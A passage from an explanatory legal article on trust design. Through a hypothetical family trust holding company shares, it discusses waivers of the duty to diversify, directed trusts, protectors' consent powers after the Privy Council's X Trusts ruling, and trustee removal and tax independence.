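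The bank won without a trial. In *Americans for the Arts v. Ruth Lilly Charitable Remainder Annuity Trust 1* (2006), the Indiana Court of Appeals held that the two parts of the clause together removed the duty to diversify. The charities relied on a state statute that prevents any clause from excusing a trustee's reckless indifference to the beneficiaries. The court held that the statute applies only to a breach of trust, and that the bank had not committed one because it had no duty to diversify.

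Under this reasoning, drafters can get around the limit on excusing recklessness by waiving the duty itself instead of the liability for breaching it. Other courts may not accept this. New York's highest court held in *Hubbell* (1951) that a clause about keeping shares cannot displace the duty of prudence. The facts in Lilly also favored the bank more than most trustees can expect. The charities' lawyers had spent over 400 hours on the draft plan without objecting to the clause, and the bank had sold within the year. A court would have less sympathy for a trustee that did nothing for 20 years.

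### A clause that requires the trustee to keep the shares

Charles Dumont, whose family had made its money from Kodak, died in 1956 and left nearly all his estate in Kodak shares. His will forbade his trustee, a bank, to sell them to diversify but allowed a sale for "some compelling reason" other than diversification. The bank kept almost all the shares until the end of 2001.

The Surrogate's Court, Monroe County, found in *Matter of Dumont* (2004) that the bank had neglected the trust. One officer, five years out of college when he started, managed it for more than 19 years and treated the shares as untouchable. A committee reviewed the trust once a year for about two minutes. The bank did not ask a lawyer what "compelling reason" meant until 1997, when the income beneficiary's lawyer pressed it to. But it regularly sold Kodak shares to pay its own commissions, which it counted as a compelling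 reason.

The judge decided that a compelling reason to sell existed by January 31, 1974, after the price had fallen from $140.88 to $116 within a year and the dividend yield had stayed very low. He ordered the bank to pay $20,958,303.31. He started with the $2.73 million that a sale would have raised after tax, added $25.76 million of compound interest over almost 30 years, and subtracted $3.84 million in dividends and $3.69 million from the eventual sale. Most of the liability was interest, which grew each year that the bank did not act.

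In February 2006 an appeal court unanimously reversed the decision. The beneficiaries had argued that the bank should have sold by January 1973, and the court held that the judge could not substitute a date a year later, which nobody had pleaded. It also found no evidence of imprudence up to January 1974 and called the judge's finding hindsight. According to Dorsey's *New York Appellate Court Reverses $24 Million* (2006), the court gave particular weight to Kodak's record before 1973, when it had outperformed the S&P 500 by nearly three to one. The court suggested that selling by January 1974 would have been imprudent.

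*Dumont* and *Janes* concerned the same bank, the same stock and much the same period. The bank lost *Janes*, where it had no instructions, and won *Dumont*, where the will discouraged a sale. But a trustee instructed to keep the shares can be liable both for selling too early, against the terms, and for holding on after an exception applies. If the deed has no exception and the company starts to fail, the trustee's safest course is to ask a court for permission to sell, though the company may fail before the court decides.

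### Giving the decision to an investment director

Family company shares are a leading reason for directed trusts. Nenno gives the example of a client who puts the stock into a long-term trust but wants to keep deciding when to buy, sell and vote it. The usual clause makes someone other than the trustee responsible for only those shares. Magill's *Allocating Fiduciary Responsibility* (2015) reprints a version from Northern Trust, where he was chief fiduciary officer. It gives a manager sole responsibility for the "special assets", and the trustee sells them only on the manager's written direction. The trustee need not review the shares, value them if they are unlisted, make recommendations, or ask the manager for instructions.

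The trust company risks little under such a clause, since simply recording a concentrated holding would rarely amount to willful misconduct. The investment director risks more, because the duty to diversify passes to him with the power to invest. If Ruth's deed appointed him without mentioning diversification, he could be personally liable for leaving 70 percent of the trust in one company. A sensible candidate would refuse the job unless the deed also waived the duty for him, but the waiver would leave the beneficiaries without a claim for an honest but disastrous decision to keep the shares.

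Northern Trust's clause makes the manager a fiduciary but lets him work for the company, accept pay from it, vote the trust's shares for himself as a director, and buy or sell interests in it. Without permission like this, few people who know the business could serve. Ruth's investment director sits on the Calder Pumps board, so he could use the trust's votes to keep his seat. He also has a personal reason to oppose a sale to a buyer who would replace the board. A deed that allows such conflicts should at least require someone else's approval before he buys shares from the trust.

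### The family's case for keeping control

There is a case for keeping Calder Pumps even if it is not the best investment. Ruth owned the company and could have sold it herself. If she wanted her grandchildren to inherit a working business in their town, a trustee who sells it to raise the median return has replaced her purpose with its own. The family may also know the company better than any buyer does, and a sale is practically irreversible.

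The evidence on whether family control improves performance is mixed. Villalonga and Amit's *How Do Family Ownership, Control and Management Affect Firm Value?* (2006), a study of Fortune 500 companies from 1994 to 2000, found that family ownership added value when the founder was chief executive, or chaired the board with a hired chief executive, and that value fell when descendants were chief executives. Those companies were far larger than Calder Pumps, but the Calders cannot assume that the company will do as well without Ruth. If it failed, relatives who work there would lose their wages as well as their inheritance.

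A trust can keep control of a family company without keeping every share. If the trust's $35 million block is the whole company, it could sell shares worth $17 million and still have a majority of the votes. The sale would cut the holding from 70 percent of the trust to 36 percent. An outside investor would probably demand a discount for a minority stake in an unlisted family company, and might want a seat on the board, but the trust would give up much less than if it sold the whole company.

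### What the protector can do

The protector's power to refuse consent to a sale of Calder shares, like the power in the deeds of the X trusts in Bermuda, guards against a hurried or cheap sale but does not reduce the risk of holding the shares.

A trigger for review would help with that risk. The trial judge in *Dumont* criticized the bank for never deciding in advance which events, such as a steep fall in the share price, should prompt a review. That remains good advice even though the decision was reversed. Kodak's share price fell about 18 percent during 1973, so a trigger set at a 15 percent fall would have prompted a review that year. The trigger would not have required a sale, and an honest reviewer might well have decided to keep the shares.

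Calder Pumps has no share price, so the deed would need other triggers for a review. It could require one if an independent valuation falls 20 percent below the previous peak, dividends drop below the amount the children need, or the company's shares exceed 80 percent of the trust's value. With $15 million in other assets, the last trigger would apply once the shares were worth more than $60 million, which is when a partial sale would be easiest. The protector should choose the valuer, since the investment director helps to run the company.

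If the review supports selling and the investment director refuses, the protector can replace him, and the threat of replacement may be enough to make him sell. But the same waiver would apply to a successor, who could also decide to hold the shares, so the deed should let the protector end the waiver after a review. Whoever was investment director would then have an ordinary duty to diversify within a reasonable time, and the beneficiaries could sue if he did not.

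## Consent powers and how far a protector may refuse

Suppose a buyer offers $17 million for just under half of Calder Pumps. The investment director wants to accept, and an independent valuer confirms that the price is fair. The protector does not dispute the price but is concerned that the buyer wants a seat on the board and has closed factories elsewhere. Ruth's deed requires the protector's consent to the sale but does not specify the grounds for refusing it.

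If the protector has only the narrow role, she must consent, because the sale is lawful and a reasonable person could decide to make it. If she has the wider role, she may refuse because she thinks the sale is bad for the beneficiaries. Like this deed, most offshore deeds don't specify the protector's role, and until recently courts disagreed about which role applied by default. The Privy Council chose the wider role on March 19, 2026, in the X Trusts case.

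### A plan that needed the protectors' consent

In 2017 the trustees of the X Trusts drew up proposals to divide the property between two branches of the family. Briggs and Richards put its value at "some billions of pounds sterling". The trustees started from two thirds for the A branch and one third for the B branch. Parts of the plan needed the protectors' consent, and after consultation the protectors indicated that they would probably refuse it, for three reasons:

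- It was unclear whether the trustees could later revoke the division.
- The shares in the family's main company might lose value unless the shareholders agreed to coordinate their votes and to offer shares to one another before selling to outsiders.
- The division was unfair between the beneficiaries.

In June 2020 the trustees asked the Supreme Court of Bermuda to approve the plan in principle. Trustees facing a momentous decision can apply for such approval, known as a blessing. The judge asks only whether the decision is lawful and one that reasonable, properly informed trustees could reach, not whether it is the best one available. In October 2020 the trial judge, Kawaley, allowed the trustees to develop the plan further. He considered the unequal split rational, though he could easily understand why the B branch thought it unfair.

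Once the judge had approved the plan, the outcome depended on the protectors' role. A protector in the narrow role applies much the same test as the court, so the complaint about unfairness could hardly have succeeded, but protectors in the wider role could stop a plan that a judge had found rational. In January 2021 the trustees asked the court which role the protectors had. The A branch, which the plan favored, argued for the narrow role, and the B branch for the wider one. The trustees and the protectors stayed neutral.

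### How the Bermuda courts arrived at the narrow role

In the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *In the Matter of the X Trusts* (2021), Kawaley accepted that the consent clause, read literally, gave the protectors a veto. But he read the deeds as a whole and found that the power to pay out capital or sell shares belonged to the trustees, and that the consent requirement was only an adjunct to it. Most of the textbook writers cited to him described a protector as a watchdog who sees that the trustees do their job properly. He thought that a settlor who wanted a less usual role for the protector would have used clearer words.

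Kawaley denied that this made the protectors a rubber stamp. They could test the trustees' reasoning, suggest alternatives and refuse if the plan was seriously misconceived, and their agreement might save the family from going to court. *Protectors Powers The Siren Song of the Narrower View* (Cooper, 2021) discusses the objection that such a protector adds nothing to what a judge could do. Kawaley answered that using a protector is cheaper and quicker for the beneficiaries than going to court.

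Bermuda's Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in February 2023. Gloster, who wrote the main opinion, gave two examples of problems she thought the wider role would cause. In the first, the trustees want to pay capital to a beneficiary, M, but the protectors think another beneficiary, N, should have some too. The trustees disagree, so the protectors refuse consent and nobody receives anything, even though everyone is acting rationally. In the second, the trustees want to pay for a young woman's university education, but the settlor insists that it would be a waste and that she should have no capital until she marries. The protectors refuse consent on that ground, and her past irresponsible conduct makes the refusal look rational. Gloster found it very surprising that protectors could do this when the trustees had already weighed the settlor's views and the young woman's conduct.

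Clarke, the court's president, added that the wider role would in some cases produce "duplication, delay, cost and conflict". Both judges feared that the protectors would become the real decision-makers and the trustees would only make suggestions.

### Why the Privy Council disagreed

Five judges heard the appeal in November 2025 and unanimously reversed the Bermuda courts. The deeds defined the protectors' powers precisely but did not explain how to use them, so Briggs and Richards asked what limits the deeds and the general law placed on those powers. They thought both sides were wrong to treat the case as a choice between two roles, one of which the settlor must have had in mind.

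The judges started from the principle that a person whose consent is needed may normally refuse it for any reason, except perhaps a bad-faith one. They gave the example of a tenant who needs the landlord's consent to sublet or keep a pet. The landlord may refuse unreasonably unless the lease or a statute forbids it. *A and 6 others (Appellants) v C and 13 others (Respondents)* (2026), the Privy Council's summary for general readers, explains that any further limit must come from an express or implied term of the document. The A branch therefore needed a term confining the protectors to checking legality, and the judges found none.

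The protectors of the X Trusts were less free than a landlord, because everyone agreed that they were fiduciaries. They could not profit from their position or let their own interests influence a refusal. They also had to use the veto for its proper purpose, a limit that the Privy Council had applied to other trust powers in *Grand View v Wong* (2022). As paid professionals, they probably also owed a duty of reasonable care and skill. Briggs and Richards called the fiduciary limits "formidable", but a protector can obey all of them and still judge the merits of a proposal, as trustees routinely do.

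#### The arguments from fiduciary duty

Brian Green, for the A branch, tried to derive the narrow role from the protectors' duties. A beneficiary of a discretionary trust, in which the trustees choose who receives what, has a right only to have them choose lawfully. Green argued that protectors exist to protect that right, so they can only check that the trustees act lawfully. Briggs and Richards replied that the beneficiaries' rights come from the whole arrangement, which includes the protectors. Green also accepted that a settlor could expressly give protectors the wider role, but if his argument were correct, such a clause would seem to be unlawful.

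He next argued that protectors owe their duties to the beneficiaries as a group, and so cannot weigh a payment that favors one over another. Trustees can, he said, because the settlor has authorized them to choose among beneficiaries. The judges answered that a fiduciary's duties depend on the job the fiduciary has taken on. A protector whose job is to approve or refuse individual payments therefore has the authority to compare the beneficiaries involved.

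The A branch also pointed out that the word "discretion" appears often in the trustees' powers but not in the consent clauses. That argument failed because the deeds also omit the word from powers that are obviously discretionary, such as the protectors' power to replace trustees in an emergency.

#### The clauses around the veto

Three other features of the deeds persuaded Briggs and Richards that the settlors had intended the wider role. The Court of Appeal had drawn the opposite conclusion from two of these features.

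| Feature of the deeds | Court of Appeal (2023) | Privy Council (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The protectors may waive the need for their consent, or give up the power for good | A power that its holder can drop is probably a minor one | A settlor would not let a watchdog against unlawful conduct stand down whenever it liked |
| If joint protectors disagree, the trustees may go ahead after consulting each of them | The consent power is subsidiary to the trustees' power | It would be odd to let trustees proceed when one protector thinks the step unlawful |
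| Consent is necessary only for payments of capital and for dealings in certain shares | Not discussed in the same terms | A settlor worried about unlawful acts would want a check on more of them |

The Privy Council's reading of the waiver clause is better. A right to give up the consent power permanently is hard to reconcile with a check on legality, but it fits a second opinion on the merits, which a family can do without once it trusts the trustees. Green suggested that protectors might waive consent in an emergency or for a step they had already approved, but neither would justify giving up the power permanently.

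The disagreement clause also fits the wider role better. Two sensible people can differ about whether a payment is wise, and it is reasonable to let the trustees decide after hearing both. If one protector believes the payment is a breach of trust, the trustees should at least take legal advice before making it.

The short list of acts needing consent is weaker evidence, because a settlor who had to pay for legal checks might well want them only for the largest transactions. Briggs and Richards also relied on the fact that the deeds did not require the protectors to be lawyers, and argued that a settlor who appoints responsible professional trustees has little reason to hire someone else merely to check that they obey the law.

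Finally, the A branch argued for an implied term. A court implies a term only if the document cannot work without it or if the term is too obvious to need stating. The X Trusts could work without a term narrowing the protectors' role, and such a term was not obvious, since the judges who had considered the question disagreed. Briggs and Richards concluded that the settlors had left the gap on purpose, trusting the good sense of the people they appointed.

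#### How far the ruling reaches

The decision rests on the wording of the X Trusts, but because that wording was standard, the same result should follow for most deeds in which a fiduciary protector has a bare power of consent. It binds the courts of Bermuda and will carry great weight in Jersey and Guernsey, whose final appeals go to the same court. A settlor can still choose the narrow role by writing it into the deed. The court did not decide whether the protectors had good grounds for objecting to the division, and the plan still needed their consent nine years after the trustees' first proposals.

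A settlor who wants a protector to have a particular role should not rely on letters or memos to prove it. The B branch offered documents from the 1990s and statements from family members about why the trustees had introduced protectors, and the Court of Appeal refused to use them to interpret the deeds. People who were not involved in drafting a deed have to be able to rely on its words decades later.

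The Privy Council's ruling does not bind courts in the American state where Ruth's trust is. But the Uniform Act gives her protector a trustee's duties here, and a trustee must consider whether a sale is wise, so the Act also seems to support the wider role. The protector may refuse the $17 million offer if she honestly and carefully concludes that the buyer would harm the beneficiaries' interests. Saving jobs at the factory would be a proper reason only so far as it served the beneficiaries or a purpose Ruth set out in the deed.

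### Deadlock, cost and duplication

The practical objections to the wider role, mainly the risk of deadlock, had carried a lot of weight in Bermuda. If the protector may check only legality, the trustee can settle a dispute by asking a court to confirm that the proposal is lawful. But when both may judge the merits, they can reasonably disagree, and neither has to give way.

Briggs and Richards accepted that deadlock can happen and apparently had happened in the X Trusts. But a settlor who requires a protector's consent to a major transaction wants the protector to be able to stop it, so the risk of deadlock is part of the design. They added that trustees and protectors have a duty to look for common ground and will find it in most cases.

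On cost and delay, they observed that the A branch had no evidence of how the wider role works in practice. A trustee that consults the protector while a plan is developing should lose little time, and any extra cost would be small relative to the value of these trusts. The point about cost holds for trusts worth billions but may not hold for smaller ones. A $50,000 review is trivial for a trust worth $2 billion but takes 2.5 percent of one worth $2 million.

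The Jersey case of *Piedmont* illustrates the delay that a consent power can cause. The trustees of two family trusts, worth about $34.8 million and $7 million, wanted to end them and distribute the money. They made a proposal in November 2019, and the protector did not agree to a distribution until February 2021. The delay was risky because payments from the larger trust would be free of American tax only while its settlor was alive and had mental capacity. But the protector was not responsible for all of the 15 months. The family's father died in April 2020, the trustees needed further tax advice, and for much of the time they refused to explain their reasoning to the protector.

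The third complaint was that a protector who judges the merits duplicates the trustee's work. An English judge had encouraged this view in *PTNZ v AS* (2020) by describing the protector's power as a joint power with the trustee. Birt (2021) answered in the Jersey case *In the Matter of the Piedmont Trust & Riviera Trust* that the two make separate decisions. The trustee chooses among everything it could do, and the protector decides only whether to consent to that choice. Birt thought a protector limited to judging legality would be redundant, because a court could do the same. He also doubted that settlors would appoint a trusted friend to judge legality when they could appoint someone with legal training.

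Birt wrote his judgment without knowing about Kawaley's, which was three weeks old when counsel brought it to his attention. He read it, added a postscript and kept his view. The Court of Appeal later held that *Piedmont* was wrongly decided, partly because the Jersey court had heard only limited argument, but the Privy Council restored the decision's authority.

### What a protector may not do

In *Piedmont*, Birt distinguished a protector's refusal from an order. The family consisted of a daughter and two sons, who were on bad terms, and seven grandchildren, one of them the daughter's child. For the larger trust, the trustees first proposed to give 4.8 percent each to the daughter and two sons, 11.5 percent to each of the sons' six children, and 16.6 percent to the daughter's child. The settlor's letters of wishes, which guide trustees but do not bind them, had suggested equal shares for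 the three branches.

The protector, a corporate fiduciary, asked why the trustees had departed from the letters. They answered its factual questions but would not give their detailed reasons. In September 2020 the protector emailed a suggested distribution closer to the letters, adding that the decision was the trustees' to make. The trustees reconsidered and in January 2021 offered a new plan with full reasons. The daughter and the sons would now receive 11 percent each, the sons' children 9 percent each, and the daughter's child 13 percent. The protector agreed, although the plan was very different from its own suggestion.

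Some of the grandchildren argued that the protector had exceeded its role by emailing a counterproposal. Birt rejected this because the email was only a suggestion. A protector may explain its concerns and discuss alternatives rather than simply answer yes or no. But it may not tell the trustee that it will consent only to one particular distribution, because that would take over the trustee's decision and use the consent power for something other than its purpose. Birt added that a protector should often agree to a plan that benefits the beneficiaries even if it can think of a better one.

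The trustees were also wrong to withhold their reasons from the protector. A trustee need not normally explain its discretionary decisions to beneficiaries, but Birt held that a fiduciary protector must have the documents and information it reasonably needs to do its job, which here included those reasons. A court can order the trustee to provide this material.

These limits answer part of Gloster's criticism. In her example of M and N, protectors who refuse to let the trustees pay M until they also pay N are using the veto to obtain a payment that the trustees have not proposed. Briggs and Richards gave a similar example of improper purpose, in which protectors use the veto to press their views on other parts of the trust's administration. The protectors may still refuse a payment to M if they think it would leave too little for N. M may go unpaid either way, so the rule depends on finding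 out the protectors' real reason. A settlor could make that easier by requiring written reasons for every refusal.

Fiduciary protectors owe loyalty to the beneficiaries, not the settlor. In a 2012 Jersey case, the court described a protector's root problem as a "misconceived view of himself as the living guardian and enforcer of the settlor's wishes". Protectors who blocked the young woman's university fees simply because the settlor disapproved would therefore breach their duty. Under the wider role, they could refuse if they had considered her position for themselves and concluded that she would waste the money, though many people would still find that harsh.

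The law is not fully settled on how much attention a protector should pay to the settlor's wishes. Birt's example of a proper refusal was one that carried out a settlor's wish that young grandchildren not receive too much too early. Elsewhere he insisted that the protector's paramount duty is to the beneficiaries. These positions are consistent if the protector treats the settlor's wishes as evidence of what is good for the family and weighs them with everything else.

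Ruth's protector could therefore tell the investment director that she would prefer a sale that gave the buyer no board seat. She could not insist on a buyer of her own choosing, or withhold consent until the distribution director paid the eldest grandchild or the buyer gave her a consulting contract.

### When a court may still step in

A court can set aside a refusal that is irrational or made for an improper purpose, even in the wider role. The Supreme Court of Bermuda quoted a leading textbook, *Underhill and Hayton*, which advises trustees to apply to the court rather than accept a refusal they reasonably believe to be perverse. The trustee then has to show what was wrong with the refusal, whereas in the narrow role the protector has to point to a defect in the trustee's proposal.

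A conflict is harder to resolve when the trustee and the protector have both made rational decisions. Birt suggested that a court might intervene if the deadlock was complete and was seriously harming the beneficiaries' interests. Courts can already break a tie between trustees who must act unanimously, and he thought it arguable that they could do the same between a trustee and a protector. He left the point undecided because nobody had argued it. Briggs and Richards quoted the passage without ruling on it.

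Such a deadlock later arose in Jersey, before the Privy Council's ruling. Mondaq's *In the Representation of Summit Services* reports that a protector's refusal left the court with two competing decisions, and the court sided with the trustee. If courts regularly side with trustees, the protector's wider role will be worth much less than it appears, since a trustee that can afford to wait and sue will usually get its way. Protectors would keep most of their veto power if courts overrode refusals only in cases of serious damage.

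Courts have also acted when the protector was missing or could not make a proper decision. In the 1990s Isle of Man case *Rawcliffe v Steele*, a trust could not function without its protector. The appeal court held that it could appoint a new one and, in an extreme case, exercise the consent power itself. In a 2020 Jersey case, the trustee wanted to pay £50,000 to a beneficiary, but there were concerns about showing the protectors the confidential information behind the request. The court examined the information, was sure the protectors would have agreed, and dispensed with their consent for that payment.

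A court has less scope to dispense with consent when the consent power protects its holder's own interest. In *Re Forster's Settlement* (1942), trustees in England wanted to advance money to the children of a settlor's second marriage and needed his first wife's consent, because the payment would reduce her share. She had moved to Austria, war had broken out, and nobody knew whether she was alive. The judge refused to let the trustees proceed without her. Gloster distinguished her position from that of a fiduciary protector.

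Finally, a court can remove a protector who misuses the office. According to Mondaq's *Removal of a Protector*, the Royal Court of Guernsey removed and replaced some of a trust's protectors in the *Billevese* case, without deciding between the narrow and wider roles. Removal is slow, and the replacement may also refuse consent, but removal helps when the problem is the individual protector rather than a genuine difference of opinion.

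### A veto compared with a power to direct

Ruth's protector can veto sales of Calder shares, and her investment director can direct them. Either can prevent a sale, but they can cause different kinds of harm.

| | Consent power | Power to direct |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The trustee, or a director if the deed gives one the decision | The director |
| What happens if the overseer does nothing | The transaction cannot go ahead | The trustee keeps things as they are |
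| Harm the overseer can cause alone | Blocking a good transaction | Ordering a bad one, or failing to order a good one |
| What a bad transaction needs | A bad proposal and a protector who approves it | A bad order within the director's power |

A protector who holds only a veto cannot start a transaction. Even if she is disloyal, she cannot sell a company the trust owns to her cousin or pay a favorite grandchild. She can only block changes, though that is a real danger if the trust holds a falling stock. A disloyal director can order such transactions, and the trust company may well obey. This is a good reason to give a veto, rather than a power to direct, to someone whom the settlor trusts but cannot supervise.

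A consent requirement gives weaker protection when the protector approves every proposal. A trustee may also take less care over a proposal if it expects the protector to catch mistakes, so the proposal may get less scrutiny than if the trustee had acted alone. Under the Uniform Act, at least, the protector's approval does not excuse a careless proposal.

Under the X Trusts, the trustees need written consent before or at the time of the transaction, so a protector who is ill or slow to answer in effect refuses. The deeds let the protectors consent in advance to a whole class of transactions or waive the requirement even after the trustees have decided, and the requirement lapses while there is no protector. None of these provisions helps when a protector is in office but doesn't answer. Ruth's lawyer could provide that silence for 30 days counts as consent, if the protector has received the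 full proposal and the reasons for it. A trustee might then send an important proposal when the protector is likely to miss it, such as in August.

### What a refusal on the merits is worth

Whether the wider role is better for a family depends on how often the protector is right and how much harm her mistakes do. No source reports how often protectors refuse or how many refusals turn out well, so the figures here are invented.

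Suppose a trustee makes 100 proposals over the life of a trust. Ten would each cost the beneficiaries $200,000, and the other 90 are sound. A protector who judges the merits stops seven of the harmful proposals but also blocks nine of the sound ones, at a cost of $20,000 each in delay and lost opportunity. A protector who checks only legality blocks no sound proposals but stops only two of the harmful ones, because most bad decisions are lawful.

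| | Merits veto | Legality check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals stopped | 7 | 2 |
| Loss avoided | $1,400,000 | $400,000 |
| Sound proposals blocked | 9 | 0 |
| Cost of blocking them | $180,000 | $0 |
| Net gain | $1,220,000 | $400,000 |

The merits veto is worth $820,000 more, even though the protector is wrong in 9 of her 16 refusals, because approving a harmful proposal costs ten times as much as blocking a sound one.

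The merits veto stops five more harmful proposals than the legality check, which saves an extra $1 million, or about $111,000 for each of the nine blocked sound proposals. If blocking a sound proposal costs more than that, the legality check is better. In general, the merits veto is better as long as blocking a sound proposal costs less than five ninths of what a harmful one would.

The ratio is also useful for larger transactions. If the buyer of the Calder shares walks away and the next one pays 3 percent less, the protector's refusal costs the trust $510,000. That is far above $111,000, but a bad sale of these shares would also lose far more than $200,000. A sale at 10 percent below their value would lose $1.7 million. Five ninths of that is about $944,000, which is more than the $510,000 lost by refusing, so on these figures the merits veto is still the better choice for share sales.

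If judging the merits costs $8,200 more per proposal than checking legality, the extra fees over 100 proposals use up the whole $820,000. A professional protector could plausibly charge that much more to review a complicated plan. An extra cost of that size also makes the merits veto a poor choice for routine payments of a few thousand dollars.

The quality of the trustee matters most. Suppose only two of the 100 proposals are harmful and the protector's accuracy is the same, so that a merits veto catches 70 percent of harmful proposals and blocks 10 percent of sound ones. The veto then gains $84,000 on average, after subtracting $196,000 for blocked sound proposals. A legality check that catches 20 percent of the harmful proposals gains $80,000. If the merits veto adds $50 in fees per proposal, the fees more than cancel its $4,000 advantage.

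Briggs and Richards reasoned that a settlor with responsible trustees would hardly need a protector to check legality. Such a settlor also has little need for a protector to check the merits, unless the trustees do not know the family. Their proposals can then be lawful and careful but still wrong for the people concerned, and a protector who knows the family may recognize this when a court would not.

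For the Calder trust, this suggests giving the protector a veto on the merits over sales of Calder shares, which are rare, large and hard to reverse, but not requiring her consent for ordinary investments. The deed should state that she may refuse on the merits, require her to give written reasons within a fixed time, and name someone to settle a deadlock. An independent valuer could settle a dispute about price. A dispute about whether the family should keep the company is harder to hand to an outsider, and Ruth may prefer to let the refusal stand.

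## Removing and replacing trustees, and who counts as independent

A settlor can let the protector dismiss and replace a trustee that charges too much, ignores letters or never proposes anything, since a veto doesn't solve these problems. If the deed doesn't give the protector this power, a beneficiary has to ask a court to remove the trustee. Under the Uniform Trust Code, removal normally requires a serious breach of trust or a persistent failure to do the job.

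### From trigger to transfer

Removal clauses differ most in what has to happen before the holder of the power can act. In 1979 Helen Wall of Wisconsin set up a trust for her daughter that let either woman remove the trustee at any time by written notice, without giving a reason. Such a clause leaves little to argue about. If the deed requires good cause, the trustee can deny that there is any and may stay in office while a court decides.

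The X Trusts allow the removal of trustees only in an emergency. According to Briggs and Richards, the clause defines an emergency to include any circumstances likely to endanger the assets or to "impair or impede the proper administration" of the trust. Because the protectors decide whether such circumstances exist, their power comes close to removal at will. But they are fiduciaries and could not honestly call one unwelcome payment an emergency.

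The holder of the power must then give notice in the form the deed requires. One trust deed, quoted in a judgment published by Jersey Law, lets the protector appoint and remove trustees "by deed delivered to the Trustees". An email would not be enough under that clause. A mistake in the form of notice can put every later act of the new trustee in doubt.

Wall's deed required any successor trustee to be a corporation that was qualified to run trusts in the United States and "completely independent" of her. A protector may ask candidates about their fees and experience, but may not make a candidate promise to pay a particular beneficiary, because a trustee that agreed in advance how it would use its discretion would breach its duty.

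Finally, the trustee holds title in its own name, so if Ruth's protector dismissed the trust company, someone would have to re-register the Calder shares, the listed securities and any land in the new trustee's name. Under the Uniform Trust Code, the old trustee must hand over the property promptly and keeps its duties until it does. Outgoing trustees often ask for a release from liability first, which can cause delay. Collas Crill's *Illusory trusts and sham trusts* describes a set of New Zealand trusts that avoided this delay with a power of attorney, which let the protector make the transfer himself. Ruth's lawyer could draft a similar power for the incoming trustee, so that the protector never handles the assets.

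### How a threat of removal changes a trustee's behavior

Suppose the trust company charges 0.4 percent a year on $50 million, or $200,000. The protector can end that income by removing the company, without proving any breach. The threat of removal can therefore discourage faults that would never justify a lawsuit, such as slow reports or a succession of inexperienced officers. The threat is credible only if the protector hears about the faults, a better trustee will take the job, and moving the trust costs little compared with the harm.

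The $200,000 is equally at risk if the trust company annoys the protector by doing its job properly. Suppose she suggests that it send the trust's legal work to her nephew's firm, which charges $90,000 a year for work that others would do for $50,000. If the company refuses, it may lose the account. If it agrees, the beneficiaries lose $40,000 a year, and the protector, who is best placed to object, made the suggestion herself.

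The trust company would have no defense if someone did sue. The protector has no power to choose the trust's lawyers, so her suggestion is not a direction that could reduce the company's duties. That should make a careful trust officer refuse, or at least ask for the suggestion in writing.

Threats of dismissal have less effect on the distribution director, because she is Ruth's friend and would lose little by leaving the post. But the protector could replace her with someone who shares the protector's preference for one grandchild. An unrestricted power to choose a successor can therefore be more dangerous than the power to dismiss.

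American judges have disagreed about how trustees respond to this pressure. In *Corning* (1955), the US Tax Court thought that "a trustee, subject to removal without cause, would probably accede to the grantor's wishes" ("grantor" is the American tax term for a settlor). If the trustee did not, the court expected the settlor to find one that would. The Tax Court took a different view in a 1993 case about Helen Wall's trusts.

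### The tax test of independence

US federal estate tax applies to property that a person gave away during life if she kept the right to decide who would enjoy it. A settlor who can appoint herself trustee counts as holding the trustee's powers. In 1979 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled that the same is true of a settlor who can only replace one trust company with another.

Wall died in 1987. She had set up trusts for her daughter and two granddaughters, all with the same Wisconsin trust company, and had never tried to replace it. The IRS nevertheless claimed another $44,948 in estate tax. Nims (1993), in *Estate of Wall v. Commissioner*, decided for the estate:

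- *Corning* was an income tax case under rules that Congress had since replaced, and the settlor there could have appointed a company that he owned.
- The Supreme Court had held in *Byrum* (1972) that a retained right means an "ascertainable and legally enforceable power". Wall could not have made a court order the trustee to pay anyone.
- A trustee that obeyed her against its own judgment would have breached its duty to the beneficiaries.
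- She could have had ordinary reasons for wanting the power. A beneficiary might move far away, or the bank might merge with one in another state.

The ruling settles what counts as a right for tax purposes, but it is weaker as a prediction of how trustees behave. Nims refused to assume a secret bargain without evidence, which is fair to a taxpayer, but a trustee can give way without any bargain. Wall never used the power, but that proves little, because the threat of removal could have been enough to influence a trustee.

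A federal appeal court had reached a similar result in *Estate of Vak* (1992), where the settlor could appoint only successors who were not "related or subordinate" to him. After the two decisions, the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 95-58* (1995) withdrew the 1979 position. It accepted that a settlor may remove a trustee and choose the next one without being treated as holding the trustee's powers, as long as the successor is not related or subordinate to her. The definition comes from section 672(c) of the tax code, in the U.S. Code's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code*, and it is a closed list:

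| Tie to the settlor | Related or subordinate? |
|---|---|
| Husband or wife | Yes, if living with the settlor |
| Parent, child, grandchild, brother or sister | Yes |
| Cousin, niece, nephew or in-law | No |
| The settlor's own employee | Yes |
| A company in which the settlor's and the trust's shares carry significant voting control, and its employees | Yes |
| A junior employee of a company where the settlor is an executive | Yes |
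| Close friend | No |
| Lawyer or accountant in independent practice | No |
| Outside bank or trust company | No |

The definition leaves out an "adverse party", meaning someone with a substantial interest in the trust that the power could harm. Ruth's daughter, who receives income for life, might be an adverse party for a power to pay capital to the grandchildren, since each payment would reduce her income. For certain income tax rules, the statute also presumes that people on the list are subservient to the settlor unless evidence shows otherwise. A settlor who wants certainty about estate tax avoids everyone on the list.

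The list is easy to apply but crude. A brother who has not spoken to the settlor for 20 years does not count as independent, but a lawyer who earns half his income from her does. Ruth's investment director would not have counted as independent while he was finance chief of Calder Pumps, because she and the trust controlled the company. He probably did once he retired, although he still sat on the board and owed her his career.

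The test also measures only closeness to the settlor. After Ruth's death nobody can be subservient to her, and the danger comes from ties to the trustee, the directors or one branch of the family. A protector who gets most of her clients from the trust company is independent under section 672(c) but a poor check on that company. The deed should also bar anyone from overseeing people she is related to, or has recently worked for or been paid by.

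Tax advisers use the same list when a beneficiary holds the removal power. *Trustee Removal Powers*, a 1991 article on IRS letter rulings, reports that the IRS then treated such a beneficiary as able to take the trust property for herself, which put it in her taxable estate even if she could not appoint herself trustee and never used the power. The IRS had softened its position by 2016. A summary of its *Private Letter Ruling 201642027* (2016) describes a trust whose adult beneficiaries could replace the corporate trustee with one not related or subordinate to them. The power did not cause tax because the trust's terms limited payments to health, education, support and maintenance.

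Some families apply the list to the directors of a family trust company that serves as trustee. In another IRS letter ruling, the company's bylaws capped related or subordinate directors at half the board, barred the head of the family from serving, and gave decisions on discretionary payments to a separate committee.

### Which law governs a removal

Because the Uniform Act excludes removal powers, the holder's duties depend on the deed, the state's other statutes, and decisions such as *McLean*.

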